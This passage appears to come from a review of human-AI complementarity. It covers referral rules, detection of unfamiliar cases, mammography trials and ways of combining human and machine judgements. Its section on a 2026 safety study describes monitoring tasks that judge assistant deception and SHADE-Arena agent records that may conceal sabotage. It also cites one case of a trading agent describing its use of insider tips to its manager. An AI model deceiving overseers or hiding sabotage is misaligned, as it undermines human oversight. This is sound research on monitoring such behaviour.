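A mammography system from Google had a similar problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test on 115,973 archived mammograms from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service, followed by a live trial run of 9,266 cases at 12 sites, in which the system's output did not affect anyone's care. The threshold had to be recalibrated because of a distribution shift between the archived and live cases. A hospital that sets a referral threshold on old scans should expect the same problem, and it can correct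 the threshold only after somebody has noticed the shift and collected cases from the new conditions.

### Learning where the person does better

Chow's rule uses a single cost c for every case, as if the radiologist were equally good at all of them. Suppose the software is right on 80 percent of scans with tiny specks of calcium and 80 percent of scans of very dense tissue, while the radiologist is right on 95 percent of the calcium scans and 70 percent of the dense-tissue scans. Chow's rule treats the two groups alike, but the hospital would do better to refer the calcium scans to the radiologist and leave the dense-tissue scans to the software.

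Madras and colleagues introduced a method in 2018, learning to defer, that can find such differences. It needs training cases with both the true answer and a person's recorded answer. For case i, let y be the truth, m the model's answer and h the person's. Let r be 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it doesn't, and let ℓ be the loss from an error. Training then looks for the model and the referral rule that together make this total as small as possible:

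Σ [ (1 − r) ℓ(y, m) + r (ℓ(y, h) + c) ]

Here c covers only the person's time, because ℓ(y, h) already counts her mistakes. If her expected loss were the same on every case, this would again give Chow's rule. The formula also changes what the model learns, because its errors on referred cases don't count towards the total loss. A small model can therefore sacrifice accuracy on the cases that people handle well to improve on the rest.

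Training a network on this total directly is hard because r is either 0 or 1, and the usual methods work by making small adjustments. Mozannar and Sontag avoided this problem in 2020 by adding "refer" to the model's list of possible answers. For each training case, the loss is −log p(y), plus −log p(refer) if the person got that case right. The first term rewards the model for the correct answer, and the second rewards it for referring cases that the person gets right. Given enough data, and ignoring the person's time, this leads to the best possible rule, which is to refer whenever the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's top-class probability.

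Even on familiar cases, a referral rule can waste a great deal of people's time. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a separate measure of the model's uncertainty to learning to defer. On chest X-rays with possible fluid around the lungs, their version referred 36 percent of patients. The ordinary version referred 69 percent and did no better, with an F1 score of 0.96 for both. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct.)

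Learning to defer has a more serious problem with unfamiliar cases. The referral rule is also a model, trained on the same archive as the classifier. It may have learned that the radiologist is more accurate than the software on calcium specks in images from the old scanner, but it has no data on how either performs with the new one. If the new images push the classifier's internal numbers out of their usual range, they can do the same to the referral rule's, and the rule may then fail to refer the cases that the radiologist should see.

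### A detector in front of the referral rule

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, acknowledge this weakness in their own system and try to repair it. Their system chooses actions, such as which interest rate to offer a borrower. That makes learning harder, because a lender's records show the profit at the rate it offered and not at the rates it didn't. So they weight the records. If loan officers offered a low rate to one in five borrowers of some type, each of those records counts five times. The AI's policy and the referral rule then learn together by maximising

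Σ [ s(x)(R − C) + (1 − s(x)) R π(a | x)/π₀(a | x) ]

where s(x) is the probability of referral, R is the recorded reward, C is the cost of the person's time, and π and π₀ are the probabilities with which the AI and the people choose the recorded action a.

They run a detector of unfamiliar cases, such as the one-class method described above, before the referral rule. Cases it finds too unlike the training data go straight to a person, and the rest go through the rule. The table gives the total reward in five of their tests; figures are comparable only within a row.

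| Test | People alone | AI alone | Referral rule | Rule plus detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, smallest shift | 1,821 | 5,090 | 5,322 | 5,253 |
| Simulation, largest shift | 1,821 | 2,555 | 2,654 | 2,978 |
| Trained on street numbers, tested on handwritten digits | 34,835 | 30,098 | 35,109 | 35,120 |
| Trained on handwritten digits, tested on street numbers | 43,066 | 6,083 | 19,912 | 43,066 |
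| Journal text, smallest training set | 425 | 347 | 327 | 425 |

The fourth row shows the failure most clearly. Street numbers are much messier than handwritten digits, and the AI did very badly on them. The referral rule should have passed nearly every case to people, but it left so many with the AI that the team earned less than half of what people earned alone. On the journal text, the rule did worse than the AI alone.

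In both of those tests, the detector restored the team to the level of people alone by sending them every case. That is a sensible fallback, but it isn't complementarity. The detector added a clear gain over people, the AI and the plain referral rule in only one of the five tests, the simulation with the largest shift. With the smallest shift, it made almost no difference.

Two features of the tests favour the detector. First, Gao and colleagues assumed in the simulation that the shift does not affect people, and in the digit tests they gave the simulated people the same accuracy on both kinds of digit. Only the journal text involved real human answers. Second, they tuned the detector on a small sample of cases from after the shift, 150 of them for the journal text. A hospital could do the same, but it would need 150 scans from the new machine with known outcomes, and it has none in the first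 weeks, when the scans are least familiar. Without such a sample, the detector sends unfamiliar cases to people by default, which helps only where people read them better than the AI does.

### Rules that people write

People can look at the new cases themselves and decide where to trust the AI, instead of relying on a detector. Lai and colleagues call this conditional delegation. Before the AI goes into use, a moderator searches comments from her own forum, checks how the AI classifies them, and writes keyword rules. The system then reports a comment only if it contains one of her keywords and the AI classifies it as toxic. The forum can review other comments manually or leave them alone.

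The researchers tested this with 240 crowdworkers, who each wrote at least ten rules for either Wikipedia comments, which were familiar to the model, or Reddit comments, which were not. A quarter of them worked without AI and wrote the kind of rule moderators already use, which reports every comment containing a given word. The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic.

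On both sites, adding the human rules made the AI more precise. On Wikipedia, the combination also did better than the rules alone. One useful keyword there was "you", which would work very poorly as a rule by itself, but the model was good at telling insults from ordinary uses of the word.

On Reddit, the AI no longer added anything to the human rules. Some slurs signalled toxicity so reliably that reporting every comment containing them worked as well as consulting the model. Participants who saw a list of the words the model relied on most did worse than those without AI when the researchers scored all their rules together. The list seems to have misled them because it included a common swear word that signals an attack in Wikipedia comments but is often harmless on Reddit. More than half of these participants used that word as a rule.

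Conditional delegation therefore made a weak model safer to use in unfamiliar conditions, but the moderators would have done as well without it. The experiment also didn't count the toxic comments that no one's rules covered. A very cautious set of rules can have high precision while missing most of the comments that a forum's moderators want to remove.

### What a detector is worth

A worked example shows how good a detector of unfamiliar cases has to be. Of 1,000 cases, 100 are unfamiliar. The AI is right on 95 percent of the familiar cases and 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones. The person is right on 85 percent of the familiar cases and 75 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

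Alone, the AI gets 915 cases right (855 familiar and 60 unfamiliar), and the person gets 840 (765 familiar and 75 unfamiliar). If the AI handled every familiar case and the person handled every unfamiliar one, the team would get 855 + 75 = 930 right.

If a system receives 100 unfamiliar cases and 900 familiar ones, a detector that flags 70 percent of the unfamiliar cases and 10 percent of the familiar ones will send a person 70 unfamiliar cases and 90 familiar ones.

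| | Cases | Accuracy | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, AI decides | 810 | 95% | 769.5 |
| Familiar, person decides | 90 | 85% | 76.5 |
| Unfamiliar, AI decides | 30 | 60% | 18.0 |
| Unfamiliar, person decides | 70 | 75% | 52.5 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **916.5** |

The team gets 1.5 more cases right than the AI alone. The person reads 160 cases for this gain, or more than 100 for each extra right answer, assuming she has time for them all. Most of the cases the detector sends her are familiar ones, which the AI reads better than she does, even though the detector's performance looks respectable.

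The handover can erase even this small gain. Suppose each referred case comes with the AI's answer, which lowers her accuracy on the unfamiliar ones from 75 to 68 percent, while everything else stays the same. She now gets 47.6 of the 70 right instead of 52.5, and the team's total falls to 911.6, which is worse than the AI alone.

The general formula follows from counting what each referral changes. Let u be the share of cases that are unfamiliar, t the share of unfamiliar cases that the detector flags, and f the share of familiar cases that it flags by mistake. Write A and H for the accuracy of the AI and the person, with subscript 1 for unfamiliar cases and 0 for familiar ones. An unflagged case stays with the AI, so it changes nothing. A flagged unfamiliar case adds H₁ − A₁ on average, and a flagged familiar case loses A₀ − H₀. Per case, the gain over the AI alone is

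u t (H₁ − A₁) − (1 − u) f (A₀ − H₀)

In the example this is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.15 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.0015, or 1.5 cases in 1,000. When the person is better on unfamiliar cases and the AI is better on familiar ones, referral pays if

t / f > (1 − u)/u × (A₀ − H₀)/(H₁ − A₁)

The right-hand side is 9 × 0.10/0.15 = 6, and the detector's ratio of hits to false alarms is 7, so it only just passes. If the person's accuracy fell to 68 percent, the ratio would have to exceed 11.25. The required ratio also rises when unfamiliar cases are rarer. If they made up 5 percent of cases instead of 10, and the person's accuracy were unchanged, it would be about 12.7, and using the same detector would reduce the team's right answers by about four per 1,000 cases.

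False alarms matter so much because familiar cases are common. A stricter threshold that flagged half of the unfamiliar cases and 2 percent of the familiar ones would give 920.7 right answers and send the person 68 cases instead of 160. A hospital that tries to catch as many unfamiliar scans as possible may therefore choose a worse threshold than a hospital that accepts missing some.

The formula treats all familiar cases as equally hard, but real cases vary in difficulty. Suppose the 90 familiar cases that the detector flags are hard ones, and the AI gets only 80 percent of them right. Sending them to the person then adds 4.5 right answers instead of losing nine, and the total rises to 930. A score that finds likely errors can therefore match a perfect separation of familiar from unfamiliar cases, even with its misses.

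### Referral in medical imaging

CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, applies learning to defer to diagnostic software that a hospital can't modify. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it to use only the software's confidence score (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022). It estimates how the AI and the clinician perform at each value of the score, using past cases with a known outcome and a clinician's decision. It then refers a case to a clinician if the score falls in a range where clinicians do better. Only 243 of the 12,169 British cases that CoDoC learned from were cancers, so the estimates are noisy. CoDoC smooths them to stop a few chance results from setting the thresholds.

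The British test used the records of 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. Double reading, the ordinary practice in which two radiologists read each scan and a third sometimes resolves a disagreement, found 67.6 percent of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.1 percent of the other women. The AI alone found 64.9 percent and cleared 93.9 percent. With CoDoC referring some cases to double reading, the figures were 68.3 and 96.9 percent, or about three more cancers found and 200 fewer needless recalls than with double reading alone.

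With other settings, CoDoC found 71.0 percent of the cancers but cleared only 95.1 percent of the healthy women. Dvijotham and colleagues also count this as an improvement, because their test allowed the share of healthy women cleared to fall by up to five percentage points. It fell by one point, which means about 250 more needless recalls for about 14 more cancers found, and not every screening programme would accept that.

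CoDoC doesn't work with every AI system. In tests on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives for three of five commercial products. For the other two, the researchers showed that no referral rule based on the confidence score could have improved results significantly.

It is less clear how CoDoC handles unfamiliar cases. Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as robust to several kinds of distribution shift, and they tested it in different countries, on different diseases and with different software. But for each task they developed and tested the system on separate parts of the available data. In one American test, CoDoC learned from 7,074 breast exams and was tested on another 7,074 from the same dataset. These results show that a hospital can probably learn a good referral rule from its own past cases, but not that the rule would still work with a new scanner. The clinicians'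 decisions also came from old records, so no cases were actually referred to anyone, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the settings "hypothetical".

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* comes closer to testing unfamiliar conditions. It studied liver scarring, using a system that splits CT scans between an AI model and a radiologist. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most severe stage, and the model was better at recognising early scarring. On a scale similar to AUROC, the system scored 0.92 on internal test data and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external sets, and it spared radiologists at least 73.7 percent of the readings. The system also adapts its model to new scans as they arrive, so referral can't be the only reason the drop was modest.

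The MASAI trial in Sweden tested referral on real patients. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, with marks from the AI to help them. The AI therefore never cleared a woman by itself, and its score determined whether a second radiologist read the scan. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI group had 29 percent more cancers detected and 44 percent less reading work.

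Finding more cancers at screening is only clearly good if fewer dangerous ones turn up later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last. Among nearly 106,000 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This ruled out an increase of 20 percent or more, as the trial was designed to do, but didn't prove a reduction. Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms.

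This is strong evidence that a human–AI team can match or beat two radiologists in ordinary screening. It can't show whether the team beats the AI alone, because no group had its scans read by the AI alone. The trial also didn't test unfamiliar conditions. Gommers and colleagues randomly divided one screening population, which is the right way to measure the AI's effect but gives both groups the same kinds of scan.

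The meaning of a score of 10 depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in the trial with a newer one. The old version gave a 10 to 87.1 percent of the cancers found by screening, and the new one to 93.5 percent. For interval cancers the share was nearly the same, at 45.0 and 44.5 percent, so under the trial's rule more than half of them would have gone to a single reader with either version. A hospital that installs the update and keeps the threshold will send a different set of women to double reading than it would have with the trial's version.

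## How human and machine judgements are combined

Under referral, only one reading of each scan counts, either the software's or the radiologist's. A hospital could instead have both read every scan independently and combine their readings into one decision using a rule. This takes more of the radiologist's time, but the rule can use her answer as well as the software's confidence, and the software has not influenced her answer.

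### Opportunity, risk and ceiling

The possible gain from such a rule depends on the cases where only one of the two is right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the opportunity as the share of cases that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong, and the risk as the share that the AI gets right and the person gets wrong. The ceiling is the accuracy of an imaginary rule that picks the correct answer whenever either of them has it.

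Take 1,000 scans from the new machine. As in the invented figures for the hospital, the AI reads 860 correctly and the radiologist 840. Suppose both are right on 780. Then only the AI is right on 80, only the radiologist is right on 60, and the ceiling is 780 + 80 + 60 = 920. In general:

AI's accuracy = both right + risk

Person's accuracy = both right + opportunity

Ceiling = both right + risk + opportunity

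The ceiling exceeds the AI's accuracy by the opportunity (the third line minus the first) and the person's accuracy by the risk (the third minus the second). A team has to beat the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate alone, so the most it can gain is the smaller of opportunity and risk, which here is 60 scans in 1,000.

In practice, a rule for combining judgements has to choose between the human and the AI without knowing which is right. If the hospital tossed a coin for each of the 140 disagreements, it would on average correct 30 of the AI's errors and overturn 40 of its correct readings, so the team would do worse than the AI alone.

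A high ceiling also doesn't prove that the person knows anything. If the radiologist's answers were replaced with random guesses of "cancer" or "healthy", the guesses would be right on about 70 of the AI's 140 errors. The ceiling would then be 930, which is higher than with the radiologist. But no rule could pick out those 70 scans, because nothing distinguishes the correct guesses from the wrong ones. The ceiling is therefore an upper limit, and it is often higher than a team can reach.

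### Weighing two judgements by Bayes' rule

The simplest way to combine two judgements is to take the more confident one. A Bayesian rule goes further and treats the person's answer as evidence that shifts the AI's probability. It needs to know how often she gives each answer when each answer is true, which engineers record in a table called a confusion matrix. For a yes-or-no question, the rule is

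new odds = AI's odds × Pr(she says cancer | cancer) / Pr(she says cancer | healthy)

Suppose a radiologist says "cancer" for 80 percent of women who have it and 10 percent of women who don't. That reading from her multiplies the odds of cancer by eight. If the AI puts the chance at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, the odds become 8 to 19, which is a chance of about 30 percent. If the AI puts it at 0.1 percent, her reading raises it only to about 0.8 percent. The AI's probability determines how far her reading can move the result, so the AI's probabilities have to be calibrated before anyone uses them this way.

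Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, tested this kind of combination on photographs. It was consistently more accurate than the person or the model alone, and as few as ten labelled examples were enough to estimate the method's parameters. A hospital with a new scanner would need more than that for breast screening. With six cancers in every 1,000 screened women, ten scans would probably include none, so the hospital could not use them to estimate how often the radiologist catches a cancer on the new images.

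The formula above also assumes that, among women with cancer and among women without it, the radiologist's mistakes are independent of the AI's. If both mistake the same harmless speck of calcium for cancer, the radiologist's agreement is weaker evidence than the factor of eight suggests. If the radiologist simply copies the AI, the factor should be one.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues published a Bayesian model of human–AI complementarity in 2022, and later work directly estimates the overlap between human and machine judgements. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) describes one such model, in which the person, like the machine, has an underlying confidence score for each possible answer. The person's scores are hidden, so the model infers them from her answer and her rating of how sure she is. The two sets of scores follow a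 joint normal distribution. Its correlation, estimated from past cases, measures how far the person and the machine tend to favour the same answers, and a second opinion should count for less when this correlation is higher.

### How overlapping errors lower the ceiling

Overlap limits every rule, including the imaginary one that reaches the ceiling. Let C be the share of cases that both get wrong, minus the share we would expect if their errors were unrelated. Shi and colleagues show that

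opportunity = Pr(person right) × Pr(AI wrong) − C

risk = Pr(AI right) × Pr(person wrong) − C

Each additional shared error therefore lowers both quantities by the same amount. If the errors in the hospital example were unrelated, the opportunity would be 0.84 × 0.14, or about 118 scans in 1,000, but with the overlap in the example it is 60. Two fairly accurate readers can add little to each other's accuracy if they make many of the same errors.

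### When a team can beat both of its members

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, work out when complementarity is possible. They divide cases into kinds. For each kind, the doctor has an average error h, the algorithm has an average error a, and the team's error is a weighted average of the two, with weight w on the doctor. The weight can vary between kinds.

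In this model, the team can't beat both members if one of them is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, if both are equally accurate across all kinds, or if the weight given to each never changes. For example, if a hospital always gives the doctor's view 30 percent of the weight, its accuracy will be somewhere between the doctor's and the algorithm's.

Write H and A for the overall average errors, and suppose the algorithm is better on average, so that A is smaller than H. The condition that Donahue and colleagues prove can be rearranged to give the team's gain over the algorithm:

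gain = Cov(w, a − h) − (H − A) × average w

The first term is large when the team relies on the doctor for the kinds of case where the algorithm is relatively weak. The second is what the team loses by relying on a less accurate person at all. The paper illustrates this with doctors who grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. There are two equally common kinds of record, and in every version of the example the doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50.

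| Version | Doctor's error (kind 1 / kind 2) | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctor | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans on the wrong one | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Leans on the right one | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Same weights, larger differences | 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the second version, the team mostly trusts the right member but still loses to the algorithm, because the covariance is 0.100 and the team needs 0.125 to match it. In the third version, the members differ more, so the same weights give a covariance of 0.175 and the team beats the algorithm by 0.05.

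The doctor and the algorithm may even do worse on the same cases. In another of the paper's examples, both make larger errors on the first kind of record (1.48 and 0.53) than on the second (0.02 and 0.47), and the team's error is again 0.45. The team's advantage depends on the gap between the two varying with the kind of record, and on the weights changing with that gap. This is somewhat reassuring for unfamiliar cases, which are often harder for both people and algorithms.

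The model assumes that the team's error on each kind of case lies between the errors of its two members. This is too strict for numerical estimates, where the average of two estimates can be more accurate than either because one is too high and the other too low.

In the model, however, any team that beats both members overall does worse than the doctor alone on at least one kind of case. If the team improved on the doctor on every kind, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor on every kind too, and then the team couldn't beat the algorithm. In the third version above, the error on the second kind of record rises from 0.35 for the doctor alone to 0.46 for the team. If those records are the scans from the new machine, the hospital has improved its average by doing worse on unfamiliar cases. To beat both members on the new scans, the team would need to recognise different kinds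 of case among them.

### The 2026 study of safety tasks

Shi and colleagues measured all of these quantities using tasks that involve judging an AI system's behaviour or answers. One set of questions asked whether an assistant's last message was deceptive, and another whether a household robot should refuse a task as unsafe. Others covered cultural knowledge, obscure facts, reasoning puzzles and which of two replies a user had preferred. The 3,957 items came from eight datasets, and 416 people recruited online made 35,613 judgements. The AI systems were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

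Three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. This affects the comparison because three laypeople together can be much more accurate than one. On the cultural questions, individuals averaged 60.2 percent and groups of three averaged 71.0 percent.

The people were right on 62.5 percent of all items and Sonnet on 65.3 percent. These figures, together with the published opportunity and risk, give the full breakdown as shares of all items.

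| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The opportunity is 12.7 percent, the risk is 15.5 percent, and the ceiling is 78.0 percent. If the errors had been unrelated, the opportunity would have been 21.7 percent, so shared errors reduced it by nine percentage points.

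Pairing either AI system with people was still more useful than pairing it with the other AI system. On the test items, Sonnet and Gemini together had a ceiling of 74.9 percent, while pairing either with people gave 78.1 to 79.1 percent. The two models' right and wrong answers were more strongly correlated with each other (0.60) than with people's (0.41).

Some of the opportunity clearly reflected knowledge rather than luck. On one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people would have accepted. Sonnet did better on the safe requests, correctly accepting 15 that people refused, while people correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused.

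However, the study's tasks are not typical of what AI systems do. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70 percent, and they rejected some on which AI scored about 96 percent. On one of those, the opportunity to improve on the AI's score would have been at most about four points.

### Why the routing rules gained so little

The researchers tried three ways to choose between the collected human and AI answers. One took the answer from whichever side was more confident. Another took the human answer when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. The last used two regressions to predict whether each side was right. Combining these rules with different confidence measures, calibration methods, datasets and human-AI pairings gave 260 configurations.

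The result reported for each configuration is that of the best available rule, judged by its performance on the test items. This overstates how well the rules would do in practice, where nobody could choose one that way. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better single source. That average gives small datasets as much weight as large ones, and the result looks slightly better when all 3,163 test items are pooled. The best rules for combining Sonnet with unassisted people then beat Sonnet alone by 0.9 points, but the ceiling was about 12 points above Sonnet.

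The rules failed mainly because confidence was a poor guide to who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, Gemini's had 0.68, and agreement among the three people had 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Rescaling the scores improved their calibration but didn't consistently make them better at identifying errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study by Yuzheng Xu and colleagues, draws the same distinction. A model that is right 65 percent of the time and always reports 65 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a router can't use that confidence to choose which answers to replace.

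The worst losses came where the AI was consistently wrong. Sonnet answered each question five times, and a common measure of confidence was how often the answers agreed. On the unsafe household tasks, all five answers gave the same wrong decision in 39 cases that people had got right. The rule broke ties in favour of the AI, so it discarded people's correct decisions in all 39 cases.

With Gemini, the regressions learned to choose the AI every time, so they missed all 418 corrections that people could have made. Always choosing the AI is sensible when a rule can't identify which cases people would correct, but it means the money spent on human judgements is wasted.

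### Routing rules on tasks they had not seen

Shi and colleagues tested whether a routing rule generalises to new datasets. They set the thresholds and regressions on items from six datasets, then applied them unchanged to two others, CulturalBench (the cultural questions) and SHADE-Arena (records of AI agents' work that may conceal sabotage).

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Threshold rule | Regression rule | Ceiling |
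|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench, Sonnet | 71.0% | 72.8% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| CulturalBench, Gemini | 71.0% | 67.0% | 67.6% | 67.0% | 83.5% |
| SHADE-Arena, Sonnet | about 61% | 68.9% | 68.9% | 69.8% | 84.9% |
| SHADE-Arena, Gemini | about 61% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 84.0% |

With Sonnet on CulturalBench, both rules beat the better single source. The gain was probably not due to chance, but it was only about a seventh of the possible gain. With Gemini on the same questions, people scored four points higher than the AI, but the rules still chose Gemini almost every time. The only gain on SHADE-Arena was 0.9 points, or one record out of 106.

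The rules did no harm compared with the AI alone, largely because they seldom overruled it. The results don't show that a rule for when to trust people, learned on some tasks, can work on others. The two datasets were new to the rules, but may have been familiar to the models or the people.

Rules based on the content of a question did not generalise well either. Shi and colleagues took patterns from the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, such as people with a search engine doing better on obscure facts about named people and places. They instructed another model, GPT-5.4-mini, to use these patterns to choose between its own answers and people's. On average, the chosen answers were about one point less accurate than the model's own, a difference well within chance. They were 4.6 points more accurate on the deception questions and 6.9 points less accurate on CulturalBench.

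Preferring people's judgements whenever Sonnet marked more than one of the proposed answers as true would have added about six points on CulturalBench. When the two disagreed in those cases, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. But this rule is easy to find only once the results are known, and it relies on nearly all the questions in that dataset having exactly one true answer. It could easily do harm on questions that often have two.

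### Help that removed useful corrections

Shi and colleagues also collected answers from people who had AI help. In one version, Sonnet offered three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini broke the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

People's overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5 percent without help, 61.7 percent with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5 percent with Gemini's smaller questions. But with Sonnet's suggestions, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the items Sonnet got right by itself and fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent on the items it got wrong. The opportunity, meaning the share of all items that Sonnet got wrong and people got right, therefore shrank from 12.7 to about 7.1 percent. With Gemini's help, accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell similarly, from 36.2 to 21.8 percent.

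Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational. Different people took part in each condition, and the records don't show that they were assigned at random. Each kind of help also came from only one model, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. On the factual questions, the assistants couldn't search the web, but the models answering alone could.

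One item shows how such a change can affect a routing rule. A trading agent had received insider tips and told its manager that it had taken them into account. The answer key counted this as honest, as did all three people who judged it without help. All three who saw Sonnet's suggestions called it deceptive, as Sonnet did. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to choose the human answer, which would have corrected Sonnet's mistake if the answer came from the unaided group but repeated it if the answer came from the group that saw the suggestions.

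### Fact-checking, and choosing what to automate

Combining human and machine judgements has worked better on single, well-defined tasks. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI rater checked the factual claims in AI output. Using the AI's confidence to choose between their judgements was more accurate than relying on either alone. An AI assistant also made the people more accurate, though they trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence than when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation.

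A router built for one task can learn whether people or the AI are more often right when the AI is uncertain, but this can differ between tasks. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet sometimes gave split answers across five attempts and also disagreed with people. In these cases, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times on CulturalBench, while people were right 11 times and Sonnet 17 times on the reasoning puzzles. A router that uses the same uncertainty threshold for both datasets will send people some questions that the AI answers better.

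Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a method for deciding which cases to automate and which to give to people, with or without the AI's estimate. Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and let V(x) be the share of cases people get right when they see x. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The method is to measure V(x) once, for the whole range of x, and give people the cases where V(x) is higher than the AI's chance of being right.

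The economists measured V(x) with 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access. At x = 0.5, where the AI's estimate favoured neither true nor false, people were right 62 percent of the time. When x was closer to 0 or 1, they would have done better by following the AI. The best policy was to automate cases where x was below 0.33 or above 0.69 and leave the rest to people.

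They then tested five policies on new participants to see whether the measured curve predicted the results. The AI alone would have scored 73.3 percent.

| Policy | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with one of three coarse estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
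| AI decides confident cases, people the rest without the estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest with the estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The last policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, so it shows complementarity, though the gain is small. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's estimate on the cases they received added 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

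Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how accurate the best possible rule would be if it combined both judgements on every statement, as in the Bayesian combinations above. Its accuracy was 75.3 percent, hardly better than dividing up the cases. For this task, getting a second opinion on every statement would have taken a great deal of human time and added almost no accuracy.

V(x) describes people, not the AI, so the economists could estimate the effect of a better model without a new experiment. With web access, GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, scored 86.4 percent on a sample of the statements. The best policy would still give people 13.9 percent of the cases, compared with 45.5 percent with GPT-4o, but it would beat the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent. These projections assume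 that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The economists also checked 20 of Sol's supposed errors and found that the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

The method relies on the AI being calibrated, which it may not be on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a new kind of statement arrives, and the AI gives each one a 90 percent chance of being true when only 57 percent are. The policy automates them all and gets 57 percent right. People shown the correct figure of 57 percent would get about 64 percent right, according to the measured curve, but the policy does not send them these cases. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate the AI when the data shift slowly. After a sudden shift, the policy keeps using the AI's miscalibrated figures until someone recalibrates it.

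## What people do with AI advice when the AI is wrong

When software advises a radiologist on every scan, she may see its answer before she has settled on her own, and the advice often overrides her judgement. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people who saw an AI's suggestions corrected only about half as many of its mistakes as people who worked without the suggestions.

People overrely on an AI system when they follow its wrong advice, and underrely on it when they reject its correct advice. They could avoid the first error by ignoring all advice and the second by following all of it, so a study that measures only one error can't show whether people use advice well.

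### Why advice changes a judgement

Anchoring is the tendency of a person's answer to stay close to the first answer she sees. If the software has marked a scan as normal, the radiologist starts from "normal" and needs a reason to move away from it. She may also look mainly for features that fit the suggestion, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

Checking the advice takes time and seldom leads to a correction. If the software misreads 5 percent of scans, a radiologist who checked carefully enough to catch half of those errors would have to check 40 scans, on average, to make one correction. If a new scanner raised the error rate to 40 percent, she would have to check only five, but she would probably go on checking as lightly as before unless she knew the rate had risen. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews research in which time pressure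 and complex tasks increased overreliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduced it.

A radiologist trusts the AI more with every correct answer she sees. This is reasonable as long as the scans stay the same, but the AI's accuracy on an old scanner is weak evidence of its accuracy on a new one.

Someone who relies on a model may find out only years later, or never, that the trust was misplaced. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin ran three randomised experiments on how people decide whether to rely on a model when they don't learn whether it was right. Participants' reliance depended on how often the model agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. This rule is sensible if confident answers are usually right. But people tend to feel confident about ordinary cases, and agreement on those is poor evidence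 of the model's accuracy on unusual ones.

### Wrong suggestions in radiology and nursing

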